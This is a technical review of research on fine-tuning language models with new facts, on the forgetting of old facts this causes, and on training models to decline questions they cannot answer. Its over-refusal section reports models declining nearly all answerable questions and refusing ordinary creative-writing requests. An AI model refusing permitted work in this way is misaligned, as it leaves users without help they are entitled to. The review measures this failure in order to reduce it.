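They then tried several ways to protect the old facts:

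| Training method | New facts learned | Held-out known facts correct |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Weight decay | 90.9% | 80.4% |
| Penalty for moving away from earlier weights | 94.9% | 80.9% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 94.8% | 82.6% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |

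Training only the attention layers kept the old facts nearly intact, but the model learned almost none of the new ones. It still learned the format, reaching 94.6% accuracy on the known training facts. This setting suits a developer who wants to change a model's style without adding facts. The paper's tables show that training all the attention weights protects old facts, although an appendix says it does not. Training only part of the feed-forward layers gave results in between. With two of their three weight matrices trained, the model learned 24.2% of the new facts and kept 88.3% of the old ones.

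Weight decay pulls all weights towards zero. Elastic weight consolidation most heavily penalises changes to the weights that seem most important for earlier knowledge. Neither method helped much when it was weak enough to let the model learn. Many developers choose LoRA partly because it alters the model less, but with LoRA the model still lost about ten points from the peak.

### Self-distillation

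Self-distillation penalises changes in the model's output probabilities instead of its weights. Kaplan and colleagues first train the model for one epoch on known facts, so that it learns the format, and save a copy as the "teacher". They then train the model, now the "student", on known and new facts together with the loss

L = L_answer + λτ² · average over tokens of KL(softmax(z_teacher/τ) ‖ softmax(z_student/τ)).

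L_answer is the usual loss on the correct answer, z stands for the logits, and KL measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. The temperature τ controls how heavily the comparison weights the most probable tokens, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The main experiments use λ = 1 and τ = 0.5.

It may seem odd that a student can learn "Varno" while the loss ties it to a teacher that prefers "Vienna". The simplest case, with λ = 1, τ = 1 and one-token answers, shows how. The loss for a single question is then lowest when the student's probabilities are halfway between the teacher's and certainty in the correct answer:

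| Answer | Teacher | Lowest ordinary loss | Lowest self-distillation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varno (correct) | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| Vienna | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Prague | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

Varno becomes the most probable answer, at about 0.69 with τ = 0.5, while Vienna stays two and a half times as probable as Prague. The student doesn't have to reduce the wrong answers' probabilities to zero, so training disturbs the network less.

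The student's answers in the last column have an entropy of 0.86 nats, or about 0.76 even with τ = 0.5. Both values are above the threshold of roughly 0.5 at which KA2L counts a question as unknown. A second round of selection could therefore pick the question about Lisk's birthplace again, even though the model's most probable answer is now correct. After self-distillation, a developer should grade the model's greedy answers against the correct ones instead of relying on entropy.

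With self-distillation, accuracy on the held-out facts finished only about two points below its peak, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as with ordinary fine-tuning. The method also worked on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, which kept about 95% of the held-out facts, compared with 85% to 86% after ordinary fine-tuning.

MaybeKnown facts were more fragile. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced the small model's accuracy on them from about 64% to 43%, whereas self-distillation kept it at 58%. A developer who tests only the facts a model knows best will underestimate the damage. Leaving new facts out of the training set does not always protect old ones. Accuracy on WeaklyKnown facts fell from about 16% to 5% when the model trained only on HighlyKnown facts, but stayed near 14% when the training set included Unknown ones.

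Using a copy of the model from before any training as the teacher slowed learning, because the penalty then discouraged the new format too. Copies from later epochs had already begun to forget. A larger λ protected more old facts but required more epochs to learn the new ones.

### A test on ordinary instructions

Most fine-tuning data is not a list of facts, so Kaplan and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and responses. They measured the quality of the trained model's responses with AlpacaEval, in which another language model compares each response with a reference response. They measured forgetting with 229 factual questions that the model had answered reliably before this training.

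| Training method | Preferred responses | Known facts correct at the end | Change from peak | Change from start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8% | 82.0% | | |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 50.5% | 79.5% | −7.4 points | −2.6 points |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 85.2% | −1.7 points | +3.1 points |
| Attention layers only | 47.2% | 86.0% | −0.9 points | +4.3 points |

Ordinary fine-tuning peaked at 86.9% after three epochs, the best score in any of the three runs. Stopping there would have kept more facts than either remedy did after five epochs. The response scores come from the fourth epoch, when ordinary fine-tuning had already fallen to 80.3%, so a developer who chose when to stop by response quality alone would have missed that peak.

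These results are weaker evidence than the controlled experiment. The difference between ordinary fine-tuning and self-distillation is 13 of the 229 questions, and AlpacaEval scores for the same untrained model varied by two points between runs. The test also measured only what the model kept, so it can't show whether self-distillation helps a model learn facts scattered through instructions.

### Three explanations for forgetting

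Fine-tuning rewards a model for answering every question, including those where it has to guess, so one possible cause of the damage is that the model learns to guess in general. Gekhman and colleagues favoured this explanation, partly because the damage spread to kinds of fact that were not in the training set. Another possibility is that the weights can hold only so many facts, so new ones push old ones out. A third is interference, in which a new fact disturbs old facts about things that the network represents in a similar way.

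Kaplan and colleagues compared these explanations by teaching Qwen2.5-1.5B facts that assigned made-up places to countries. Some places had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, while others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The questions, countries and training procedure were the same for both. If the cause were a general habit of guessing or a shortage of space, both kinds of name should do similar damage.

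The model learned all the new facts in every run, but learning about a million places with name-like labels lowered its accuracy on real places by 39 points. When the new places had random identifiers instead, the loss was between 0 and 4 points at every scale from a thousand facts to a million. With name-like labels, the loss was 38 to 41 points whether the answers were real countries, invented countries or random codes.

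Kaplan and colleagues also replaced one or two pieces of each name-like key with pieces of random identifiers. They measured how closely the untrained model's hidden states for each kind of key resembled those for real cities, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction. They then taught the model 10,000 facts of each kind:

| Kind of place name | Similarity to real cities | Loss on known facts |
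|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Name-like, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Name-like, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The steady increase is good evidence for interference. Limited capacity seems unlikely to be the main cause at this scale, since the model stored a million facts under random identifiers with little loss, though it might matter with many more facts. A habit of guessing is harder to rule out, because a model could learn to guess whenever a place's label looks like a name and treat identifiers as a separate exercise. But that would explain new guesses about unfamiliar places better than it explains errors about places the model knew well, so guessing is probably at most part of the cause.

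Changes inside the network are consistent with this. In every condition, the hidden states for held-out places shifted by about 5% in the first epoch, as the model learned the format. The shift then grew to 11% with name-like keys but stayed near 5% with random identifiers or self-distillation.

### Why overlap and margin matter

Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern with a simplified memory. Suppose that a network stores all its facts in one matrix W. Each subject x has a key k_x, the vector that represents it, and each answer y has an output vector u_y. The matrix is the sum of one product for every stored fact, and the score of an answer is

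s_y(x) = u_yᵀWk_x, with W = Σ u_answer(x) k_xᵀ.

The model gives the answer with the highest score. Forgetting then follows in four steps.

1. Training on a new fact with key k_new and answer a changes the matrix by η(u_a − ū)k_newᵀ. Here η is the learning rate and ū is the average of all the answer vectors, weighted by the probabilities the model currently gives them. The change raises the score of a relative to the answers the model now prefers.
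2. The same matrix also serves the old facts. For an old subject with key k_old, the score of answer y moves by ηu_yᵀ(u_a − ū) × ρ, where ρ = k_newᵀk_old is the overlap between the two keys. If the keys are at right angles, ρ is 0 and the old fact doesn't move at all.
3. Many new facts push an old one towards many different answers, so the pushes partly cancel. As in a random walk, their typical total grows with the square root of S, the sum of the squared overlaps. Four times as many new facts with the same overlap double the disturbance.
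4. The model forgets the old fact when the disturbance exceeds its margin m, the lead of the correct answer's score over the runner-up.

Together, these steps give

P(forget) ≈ g(m / (η√(S/d))),

where d is the number of dimensions of the vectors and g is a function that falls as its input rises. Forgetting becomes more likely with more new facts, greater overlap or a higher learning rate, and less likely with a larger margin.

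Suppose a model scores Italy 2 points higher than Greece as the location of Milan, and learning "Bergadena is in Greece" raises Greece's score for Bergadena by 4 points relative to Italy's. If the keys for the two cities have length one and an overlap of 0.7, Greece also gains 2.8 points for Milan, and the model now places Milan in Greece. With an overlap of 0.1, Greece gains only 0.4 points, and the model still places Milan in Italy. If Italy had led by 5 points, the model would place Milan in Italy at either overlap. This fits the larger losses on MaybeKnown facts, where the correct answer presumably leads by less.

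The model may also explain why penalties on the weights do so little. They limit the size of a change regardless of which old facts it affects, whereas self-distillation directly limits changes in the scores. In another test with 10,000 name-like places, a penalty on only the teacher's 76 most probable tokens worked about as well as one on the whole vocabulary, while a penalty on 76 random tokens did not help.

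The formula does not fit all the measurements. For a million random identifiers with a similarity of 0.45, S would be at least 200,000. For 10,000 name-like places, it can't exceed 10,000. The formula therefore predicts more forgetting from the identifiers, yet they caused a loss of at most 4 points, compared with 10.3 for the name-like places. For identifiers, the overlap relevant to forgetting must be much smaller than the measured similarity, perhaps because all hidden states share a large component. The derivation also assumes that the keys stay fixed, but they moved in the experiments. Kaplan and colleagues present the formula as a qualitative account, and it is best used as one.

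### Similar questions suffer most

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used invented facts to control what the model knew in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (ACL 2026 proceedings). They gave each of 3,000 fictional people a birth year, a death year, a university subject and a university. They then taught Qwen2.5-1.5B the biographies of 2,000 of these people through continued pretraining, and kept half of those for testing. The other 1,000 people remained unknown to the model.

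They then fine-tuned the model on questions about all four attributes. In the baseline, every question was about a known person. In each variant, the questions about one attribute were only about unknown people. Accuracy on that attribute for the test people fell by about half or more, from 54.9% to 25.2% for birth years. Accuracy on the other three attributes fell by at most about three points, and accuracy on real facts from Wikidata fell by two to six points.

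Known examples of the same kind gave a lot of protection. When Dang and colleagues replaced only some of the questions about an attribute with questions about unknown people, accuracy fell slowly until unknown people dominated. When they removed the remaining known examples, even a few unknown people greatly reduced accuracy. Real facts followed the same trends. The protection from known examples may explain why larger models lost much more accuracy in one paper than in the other. Kaplan and colleagues mixed equal numbers of known and new facts of the same kinds, and their larger models lost 11 to 12 points. When Dang and colleagues made one attribute entirely unknown, Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-32B lost 81% and 74% of their accuracy on it after a single epoch.

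Dang and colleagues also found that, among tasks that require some reasoning, the damage spread more to tasks with similar wording than to tasks with similar meaning. One such task was working out whether a person's birth year is odd. Training on unknown people reduced accuracy on the same task by 25.6%. Accuracy fell by 16.6% on a task with nearly the same words but a different meaning, such as asking whether the year is even, and by only 6.7% on a task with the same meaning in quite different words.

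This result is compatible with the interference account but suggests a change to it. Kaplan and colleagues describe the overlap between name-like keys as semantic, but Bergadena also shares pieces of text with Bergamo, so their experiment can't separate the effect of meaning from that of spelling. If a key represented only a person's name, learning unknown birth years should also have damaged the model's knowledge of the same people's universities. The key probably reflects the whole question, including its wording.

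Learning about unknown people reduced the attention that the middle and later layers gave to the name in the question, and accuracy fell along with it. When Dang and colleagues added a penalty for changes in the attention layers' output, the model lost less accuracy on the affected attribute. The same penalty slightly reduced accuracy when all the training facts were known, because training on known facts normally strengthens attention to names.

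KnownPatch, a practical remedy, puts known facts at the end of training. In the hardest test, all the earlier examples concerned unknown people. When known examples made up the last 20% of the training data, accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on known people. Even 5% worked much better at the end than shuffled among the other examples. The method also helped with attributes missing from the final examples, so its benefit isn't limited to the kinds of fact rehearsed there. A developer who uses it should also check that the model retains the new facts after this last stage.

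### Why unknown examples helped in KA2L

These findings seem to conflict with those of Yin and colleagues, whose models did better after training on 5,000 unknown questions than on 5,000 known ones. No experiment has directly compared the two approaches, so the explanations below are inferred from differences in their design.

The best candidate explanation is that the studies define "unknown" differently. Gekhman and colleagues call a fact Unknown if the model never gives the right answer. KA2L calls a question unknown if the model's answers vary, even when many of them are right. In one of its examples, seven of ten answers correctly name the Pittsburgh Steelers as the American football team with the most Super Bowl wins. In another, two of ten correctly say that Häagen-Dazs ice cream comes from the United States. Gekhman and colleagues' scheme, SliCK, would probably grade such facts MaybeKnown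 or WeaklyKnown. KA2L's known group consists mostly of facts the model gets right every time.

On this reading, the two papers agree about the direction of the effect. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiment too, fine-tuning on MaybeKnown facts or the natural mixture gave better results than fine-tuning on HighlyKnown facts, by about three points at early stopping. In KA2L, however, Llama-3.1-8B gained 6 to 12 points from unknown questions. The scores are on different scales, but the definition alone may not explain such a large difference.

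Short training is a less convincing reason. Yin and colleagues trained for only three epochs, but they updated Llama's weights after every eight examples, or about 1,900 times for 5,000 questions if each run used one processor. Gekhman and colleagues used batches of 128 and made about 2,400 updates over 50 epochs, with early stopping after roughly 240 to 480 updates. The comparison is imperfect because each fact appeared far less often in KA2L, but its models still had plenty of opportunity to change. Dang and colleagues also found heavy losses after a single epoch. KA2L's use of LoRA would have reduced the damage, but Kaplan and colleagues' results suggest that some would have remained.

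The metrics probably matter more. KA2L doesn't score old facts separately, so its average can hide forgetting. If a model learns 150 of 1,000 test facts and forgets 50 others, its average still rises by ten points. Gekhman and colleagues' test contained none of the new facts, so gains on those could not hide the losses. Short answers also score higher on KA2L's metrics, but this explains less of the difference between training on known and unknown questions, because both teach that format.

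A researcher could settle the question by grading KA2L's selected questions with SliCK, training one model on the sometimes-correct ones and another on the never-correct ones, and testing both on held-out known facts. If the definition explains the conflict, most of the damage should come from training on the never-correct questions.

### What to mix in, monitor and stop on

A developer filling gaps should include known facts of the same kinds as the new ones, phrased in the same way. If the new facts are birthplaces of obscure botanists, birthplaces the model already knows are a better choice than capitals it knows. Equal numbers of known and new facts are a reasonable start, and the known half should include facts that the model only sometimes recalls. In the invented pool of 1,000 questions, the developer could train on the 250 gaps that annotators found, the 100 unsure answers that turned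 out to be right, and 150 of the confident answers, once annotators have checked them. A public database can supply more known facts at little cost.

Mixing alone is not enough, because Kaplan and colleagues' models lost 11 to 15 points with an equal mixture. Self-distillation has the best evidence when the model must learn new facts. It requires a saved copy of the model and an extra pass through that copy for each batch, but no additional labels. Saving some known examples for the end of training is an easy alternative, although neither paper tested it together with self-distillation.

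The held-out known facts should also resemble the new ones, since an unrelated test could miss most of the damage. For Lisk, they might include the birthplaces of other botanists and facts about other villages. A second group should cover different subjects, and a third should contain facts that the model recalls only sometimes, which it is likely to lose first. Although testing whether the model has learned a new fact requires fresh wording, tests of old facts should also include questions worded like the training examples, because the damage is greatest on those.

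A drop of two or three percentage points could also easily be chance if the test has only 200 held-out facts, since each fact is worth half a point. The same drop on a test of 1,000 facts would be much less likely to be chance.

The developer should test the model after every epoch and save each version. Accuracy on old facts often rises at first as the model learns the format, so later results should be compared with the peak. A sensible rule is to stop when accuracy on the new facts stops improving, or when accuracy on any group of old facts falls more than a chosen amount below its peak, for example two points. If the drop in old facts triggers the stop, the developer can go back to the last acceptable version and try again with a stronger self-distillation penalty, more known examples or fewer new facts. Training for longer in the same way would probably add new facts but damage more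 old ones.

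## Training the model to admit what it does not know

A developer who has found 250 gaps doesn't have to fill them all. Researching the answers costs money, training on new facts can damage old ones, and some facts may not be worth the expense or the risk. The developer can instead use the same measurements to decide which questions the model should decline. If a model doesn't know where the botanist Teodora Lisk was born, training can teach it to say so instead of answering "Vienna", though it still won't know her birthplace.

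### What sets a model's guess

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that a model struggles to learn the answers to unfamiliar training questions one by one, but can still lower its average loss by learning a single response that suits all of them reasonably well. They call this response a "blind guess":

P_unf = argmin_P Σ L(P, sᵢ),

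where the sum covers only the unfamiliar training examples, sᵢ is the target or reward for example i, and L is the loss. The guess doesn't depend on the question. In supervised fine-tuning, it is simply the mix of targets in the unfamiliar examples, so if those targets all read "I don't know", the guess is "I don't know".

Kang and colleagues tested how unfamiliar fine-tuning questions affect a model's answers, mainly with Llama-2-7B. In one experiment on MMLU, the correct options for familiar training questions were spread evenly over A to D, while the targets for unfamiliar ones were half B and half C. As test questions became less familiar, the model's predictions moved towards that same split between B and C. On trivia questions, they trained two models on equal numbers of "I don't know" targets. One model was given these targets for questions it got wrong in most of 12 attempts, and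 it declined more often as test questions became less familiar. The other was given them for random questions, and it declined equally often whether or not it knew the answer. Developers therefore need to measure what a model knows before they can train it when to decline.

In reinforcement learning, the rewards determine whether a model guesses or declines when it is unsure. Kang and colleagues gave 2 points for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. Their models guessed on unfamiliar questions when declining also scored −3, but declined when it scored 0. If p is the chance of being right, the expected score for answering is 2p − 3(1 − p), which is higher than the 0 for declining only when p is above 0.6. A developer can raise or lower that threshold by changing the penalty for a wrong answer.

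### Relabelling the unknown questions

*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023), an early method, tests the model once on every training question. The training target for each question is the correct answer, followed by a question about whether the model is sure, and then "I am sure" if the model answered correctly or "I am unsure" if it did not. A variant replaces the answer itself with an expression of uncertainty, and many later methods use "I don't know" in this way.

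Zhang and colleagues scored the models by average precision, which is high when right answers get more confidence than wrong ones. On MMLU subjects that appeared in training, LLaMA-13B scored 68.9 with R-Tuning and 51.9 with ordinary fine-tuning. The two smaller models gained less than one point on those subjects. On unfamiliar subjects in another question set, LLaMA-7B did worse with R-Tuning than with ordinary fine-tuning (74.6 versus 78.1).

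Another version of the method measures uncertainty instead of errors. It samples ten answers per question and labels "unsure" the half of the questions whose answers have the highest entropy. This generally gave better average precision, but the fixed share is arbitrary, since a model may know the answers to far more or far less than half of the questions. This version can also mislabel consistent errors. If the model always answers "Vienna" when asked about Lisk, its answers have zero entropy, so it would be trained to give the correct answer, "Varno", and add that it is sure.

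### Weighting examples by a knowledge score

A single answer is a poor test of a fact the model gets right half the time. Knowledge-Weighted Fine-Tuning, the method in *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026), samples five answers to each question, each after a different set of three solved examples. The knowledge score s is the share of answers that are correct. Each example's loss is then multiplied by

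w = (5s + 1) / 6,

so a fact the model always gets right has a weight of 1 and one it never gets right has a weight of 1/6. If the score is 0, the target is the correct answer followed by a special "I don't know" token. Placing the token last lets the model produce an answer before signalling doubt, and a developer who only wants answers can suppress it.

The main tests used Llama-3.2-3B on general questions (HaluEval), medical questions (MedQA) and school science questions (SciQ). The R-Tuning models, included for comparison, used the same token. The third column in the table can be calculated from the published accuracy and the other two percentages.

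| Questions and method | Right answers marked "I don't know" | Wrong answers marked "I don't know" | Marked answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, R-Tuning | 50% | 90% | 80% |
| HaluEval, knowledge-weighted | 11% | 56% | 92% |
| MedQA, R-Tuning | 75% | 90% | 83% |
| MedQA, knowledge-weighted | 22% | 51% | 91% |
| SciQ, R-Tuning | 44% | 74% | 48% |
| SciQ, knowledge-weighted | 4% | 22% | 78% |

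Of the medical answers the R-Tuning model marked as uncertain, 83% were wrong, but it got 80% of all the medical questions wrong, so marking answers at random would have done almost as well. The knowledge-weighted model's marks were much more informative, but it left nearly half of its wrong medical answers and over three quarters of its wrong science answers unmarked. A hospital might prefer a model that marks more of its wrong answers, even if it also marks more correct ones.

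Grading and weighting both contributed to the improvement. Grading answers on exact wording gave 67% of the HaluEval questions a score of 0. When another language model judged the meaning instead, that fell to 48%, and the share of right answers that the trained model marked fell from 25% to 11%. With meaning-based grading but equal weights, it marked 22% of right answers. Adding the token to the weights lowered Llama's average accuracy from 39.2% to 37.0%, below the 38.0% it reached with ordinary fine-tuning.

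### Removing claims the model can't recall

Long responses contain many claims, and a model may know some but not others. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, therefore edit the training responses claim by claim. Their method, Recall Rewrite, has five steps:

1. A stronger model splits each response into claims and sets aside those that need no stored knowledge, such as opinions.
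2. It writes five questions about each remaining claim.
3. The model that will be fine-tuned answers each question twice, without seeing the response.
4. The claim counts as known if at least two questions produce a supporting answer and at most two produce a contradicting one.
5. The stronger model rewrites the response without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little remains.

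If a response introduces Lisk as a nineteenth-century botanist from Varno, the edited version would keep her century and profession but omit the village. The model then learns from the training data to write about people without inventing birthplaces.

Becker and colleagues applied this to 3,468 conversations and fine-tuned Qwen3-4B. They then asked for descriptions of 500 varied subjects (WildHalu) and 500 biographies, and checked each claim against online sources:

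| Result | Ordinary fine-tuning | Recall Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| WildHalu: refusals | 2 | 55 |
| WildHalu: supported claims | 8,059 | 6,157 |
| WildHalu: share of claims supported | 76.6% | 84.2% |
| Biographies: refusals | 4 | 252 |
| Biographies: supported claims | 5,061 | 2,561 |
| Biographies: share of claims supported | 36.0% | 56.2% |

These figures imply that unsupported claims in the biographies fell from about 9,000 to 2,000, while supported claims fell by 2,500. On WildHalu, where the model was mostly right and so had less to gain from caution, it lost 1,900 supported claims and only about 1,300 unsupported ones.

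The paper's headline score for biographies rose from 34.1 to 76.4, but it counts every refusal as fully correct, and the 252 refusals account for about 50 of the 76 points. Becker and colleagues describe the result as a more conservative policy and report that almost all the refusals were about subjects on which the ordinary model made things up.

A further experiment varied how many of the factual claims in the training responses were known. Every version had 302 refusals and 1,777 other responses. The model refused 214 of the 500 biographies when all the claims were known, 13 when half were, and 4 when none were. Kang and colleagues' blind guess offers a good explanation. Refusing becomes the default when refusals are the only examples about unfamiliar facts, but many other examples that state unfamiliar facts confidently will outweigh them. The responses also contained fewer claims when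 the known ones were missing, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large change.

If developers fill some gaps and teach refusals for others in the same training run, the examples that fill gaps may teach the model to answer unfamiliar questions in general, which would work against the refusals. No experiment here tests that combination directly, so a developer should compare it with training in two stages.

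### Fewer errors, less information

Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, measured the loss of information separately from the gain in accuracy. They score each claim in a training response by the probabilities the model gives its tokens, ignoring alternatives that would make a different kind of claim. For each token, they compute

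probability of alternatives with the same meaning / probability of alternatives with the same or a contradictory meaning.

Suppose the model continues "Lisk was born in" with "Varno" at a probability of 0.3, "Vienna" at 0.2 and "1850" at 0.5. The year answers a different question, so it is left out, and the score for "Varno" is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2) = 0.6. A claim's uncertainty is 1 minus the product of its tokens' scores. Because the method scores the claim in the training response rather than the model's own answer, it can catch a confident error. If the model is sure of "Vienna", it gives "Varno" a low probability, so the claim's uncertainty is high.

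The first version of their method, UNIT-cut, removes the most uncertain quarter of claims and has a language model rewrite the rest. To measure informativeness, GPT-4o compared each response with one from a baseline model and chose the more informative, ignoring whether it was true. A score of 50 would mean a tie. After training on the whole of LFRQA, a set of long answers to specialist questions, the results were:

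| Model and test | Claims true: original data | Claims true: UNIT-cut | Informativeness: original data | Informativeness: UNIT-cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, biographies | 50.2% | 70.5% | 15.6 | 10.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, WildHalu | 73.8% | 88.9% | 18.8 | 10.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, biographies | 49.6% | 54.4% | 47.5 | 39.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, WildHalu | 80.6% | 83.1% | 39.9 | 45.2 |

Truthfulness improved in all 32 comparisons across models, data mixtures and tests. Informativeness always fell for Llama but often rose for Qwen on WildHalu. Part of the measured loss in informativeness is harmless, because the judge also counted false details as informative.

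Becker and colleagues also tested UNIT-cut on their own data. In biographies, it raised the share of supported claims from 36.0% to 45.1%, with almost no drop in their number and only three refusals. It is therefore a milder alternative to Recall Rewrite, and it takes less compute to run.

Wu and colleagues' second version, UNIT-ref, keeps the original response and adds a list of the claims the model is unsure about. It had no significant effect on the truthfulness or informativeness of the responses. Wu and colleagues scored the lists by averaging the share of uncertain claims that the model listed and the share of certain claims that it left out, so guessing scores 50%. On biographies, Llama trained on all of LFRQA scored 69.0%, so it had learned to report its uncertainty fairly well. It scored only 54.2% when they counted false claims instead of uncertain ones. The uncertainty measure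 itself predicted false claims only weakly, reaching 64.5% even with the best possible threshold.

Training can sometimes reduce errors without losing correct information. Kang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model to write biographies and plot summaries, with a second model estimating the rewards. They fine-tuned this reward model from a base model, using samples that the same base model had generated. Unfamiliar claims in those samples were mostly false, so the reward model learned to give unfamiliar claims low rewards. The model trained with these rewards produced far fewer false facts than one trained with ordinary fine-tuning, and at least as many true ones. The method requires fact-checking the samples, but this takes far fewer checks than fact-checking every response during training.

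### Calibration with verified answers

A developer can also adjust a model's confidence without giving it a fixed phrase for declining. Chen and colleagues do this after the stage that expands the model's knowledge. They return to the original 110,000 questions and use GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples a group of answers and favours those with above-average rewards. They add a term that depends on the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, averaged over each response:

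L_cal = (1/G) Σ αₖHₖ,

where G is the number of answers in the group, Hₖ is the average entropy of answer k, and αₖ is +1 if the answer is correct and −1 if it is wrong. Minimising this term lowers entropy on correct answers and raises it on wrong ones. The full loss is

L = L_GRPO + λ₁L_KL + λ₂L_cal,

where L_KL keeps the model close to its starting point and both λ values are 0.001. The method needs a verified answer to every question.

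The extra term could help most when all the sampled answers to a question get the same reward. If every sampled answer about Lisk is "Vienna", for example, no reward is above average, and the model learns nothing from the question through GRPO. The extra term still raises the entropy of those answers, which might make the error detectable in the next round of selection. Chen and colleagues make a similar argument about missing rewards, but they don't test whether confident errors become easier to find.

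The extra term improved accuracy only slightly. Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy over eleven question sets was 29.15% before this stage, 43.91% after plain GRPO and 44.97% with the extra term. Llama-3.1-8B reached 49.71% with plain GRPO and 51.44% with the full method. Most of the improvement therefore comes from ordinary reinforcement learning on correct answers.

Most of the improvement in calibration also came from plain GRPO. The average gap between Qwen's confidence and its accuracy was 60.41 points in the untrained model, 28.85 after plain GRPO and 27.33 with the extra term. If a model is overconfident throughout, each point of accuracy it gains narrows the gap by one point, even when its confidence stays the same. The extra term raised accuracy by 1.06 points, so it can have lowered average confidence by only about half a point. The remaining gap of 27 points is still far too large to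 treat the model's confidence as a probability.

### Over-refusal

Chen and colleagues also tested Qwen on a set of answerable and unanswerable questions, with instructions that allowed it to reply that the answer is unknown. One of the baselines, "Know What", trains a model on labels that record whether its answers were correct. It declined 97.95% of the answerable questions:

| Method | Answerable questions declined | Answerable questions answered correctly | Unanswerable questions declined |
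|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 42.4% | 31.7% | 66.9% |
| Know What | 98.0% | 29.1% | 98.2% |
| Plain GRPO | 78.8% | 46.6% | 94.6% |
| GRPO with calibration | 36.6% | 49.2% | 79.1% |

Know What has the best result in the last column, even though it declined both kinds of question almost equally often. The first two percentages in its row add up to more than 100, apparently because a response can contain both a correct answer and a refusal. In one of the paper's examples, the GRPO model gives an aircraft's passenger capacity and then adds that the answer is unknown. Such responses are confusing, but they still give some of what the model knows.

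The unanswerable questions are also a poor substitute for questions about facts the model doesn't know. One is whether time would stop if everything in the universe stopped moving, which nobody can settle. A model can learn to recognise such questions by their subject matter without learning to tell whether it knows a particular fact, such as Lisk's birthplace.

Recall Rewrite has the same problem on questions with invented concepts. In one balanced set, it declined 79% of the unanswerable questions, up from 51% after ordinary fine-tuning, but its precision implies that it also declined about 47% of the answerable ones, up from 24%. In a test of instruction following, it refused 30 of 541 requests, mostly requests for creative writing, where a lack of factual knowledge hardly matters.

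Unreliable labels cause much of the damage. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, report that relabelling every question a model got wrong as "I don't know" reduced its accuracy on TriviaQA from 45.05% to 28.57%. They found many pairs of questions that the model represented almost identically, although one was labelled with an answer and the other with a refusal. A model can't easily learn to answer one and decline the other, so it may decline both.

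Their remedy, CRaFT, selects training examples by certainty as well as correctness. It keeps the answers to questions the model gets right with the most certainty, and teaches the model to refuse those it gets wrong with the least certainty. This reduces the number of conflicting pairs, but it also leaves confident errors out of the refusal examples. If the model always answers "Vienna" to the question about Lisk, CRaFT is unlikely to teach it to decline that question.

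### Measuring again after training

"I don't know" is a correct training target only for versions of a model that lack the answer. If a developer teaches the model Lisk's birthplace and later reuses old refusal examples about it, those examples train the model to withhold a fact it now has.

The labels can go out of date even without new facts. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B only on questions it already answered correctly and with certainty, then regraded its other answers. The model improved on 69% of the MMLU questions where it had given the correct option a probability below 0.5. Some of these improvements may have been small, but they show that training on familiar material can change which questions a model is able to answer. Their method, CRaFT, therefore uses this short training run to find the questions on which the model is improving, removes them from the refusal examples,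 and trains the original model on the remaining examples.

The same confidence score can also mean something different after further training. After a second round of expansion and calibration, Qwen's accuracy on SearchQA, a set of quiz questions, rose from 78.4% to 84.1%, but its average calibration gap doubled from 9.6 to 19.2 points. Overconfidence alone would require an average confidence above 100% to produce that gap, so the model must have been underconfident on at least some questions. A confidence threshold chosen after the first round would then select facts the model had since learned to answer well. Probes also need to be rechecked after fine-tuning, because it changes the hidden states they read.

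If a model answers "I don't know" in all ten samples, the semantic entropy is 0, and KA2L would count the question as known. A developer who wants to fill more gaps later must therefore count refusals separately or suppress them during sampling. The token used in Knowledge-Weighted Fine-Tuning makes refusals easy to count or suppress.

It makes sense to fill the chosen gaps first, grade the new model's answers, and only then teach it to refuse questions about facts it still lacks. If the model also needs safety training, the order of the two kinds of refusal training may matter too. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found that teaching a model to refuse harmful requests before teaching it to decline unknown questions substantially reduced its general ability and factual accuracy, while the reverse order preserved both.

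After the last stage, the developer should test the held-out known facts again and count refusals separately from wrong answers. If the model declines to say where Darwin was born but answers correctly when the developer suppresses refusals, the fact is still in the weights. The developer should then correct the refusal examples instead of teaching the fact again.

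## Retrieval as the alternative

A model that has learned to decline questions about Teodora Lisk's birthplace makes fewer errors, but it still can't provide the answer. Retrieval augmentation supplies it without any training. When someone asks, a search system finds Lisk's entry in a biographical dictionary and adds it to the model's input before the model responds.

### From documents to an answer

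A basic system works in four steps.

1. Index. Before any questions arrive, the system splits the documents into passages and stores an embedding of each one. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* used passages of 1,000 tokens, each sharing 300 with the next. The overlap makes it less likely that a cut will separate "She was born in Varno" from the sentence that names Lisk.
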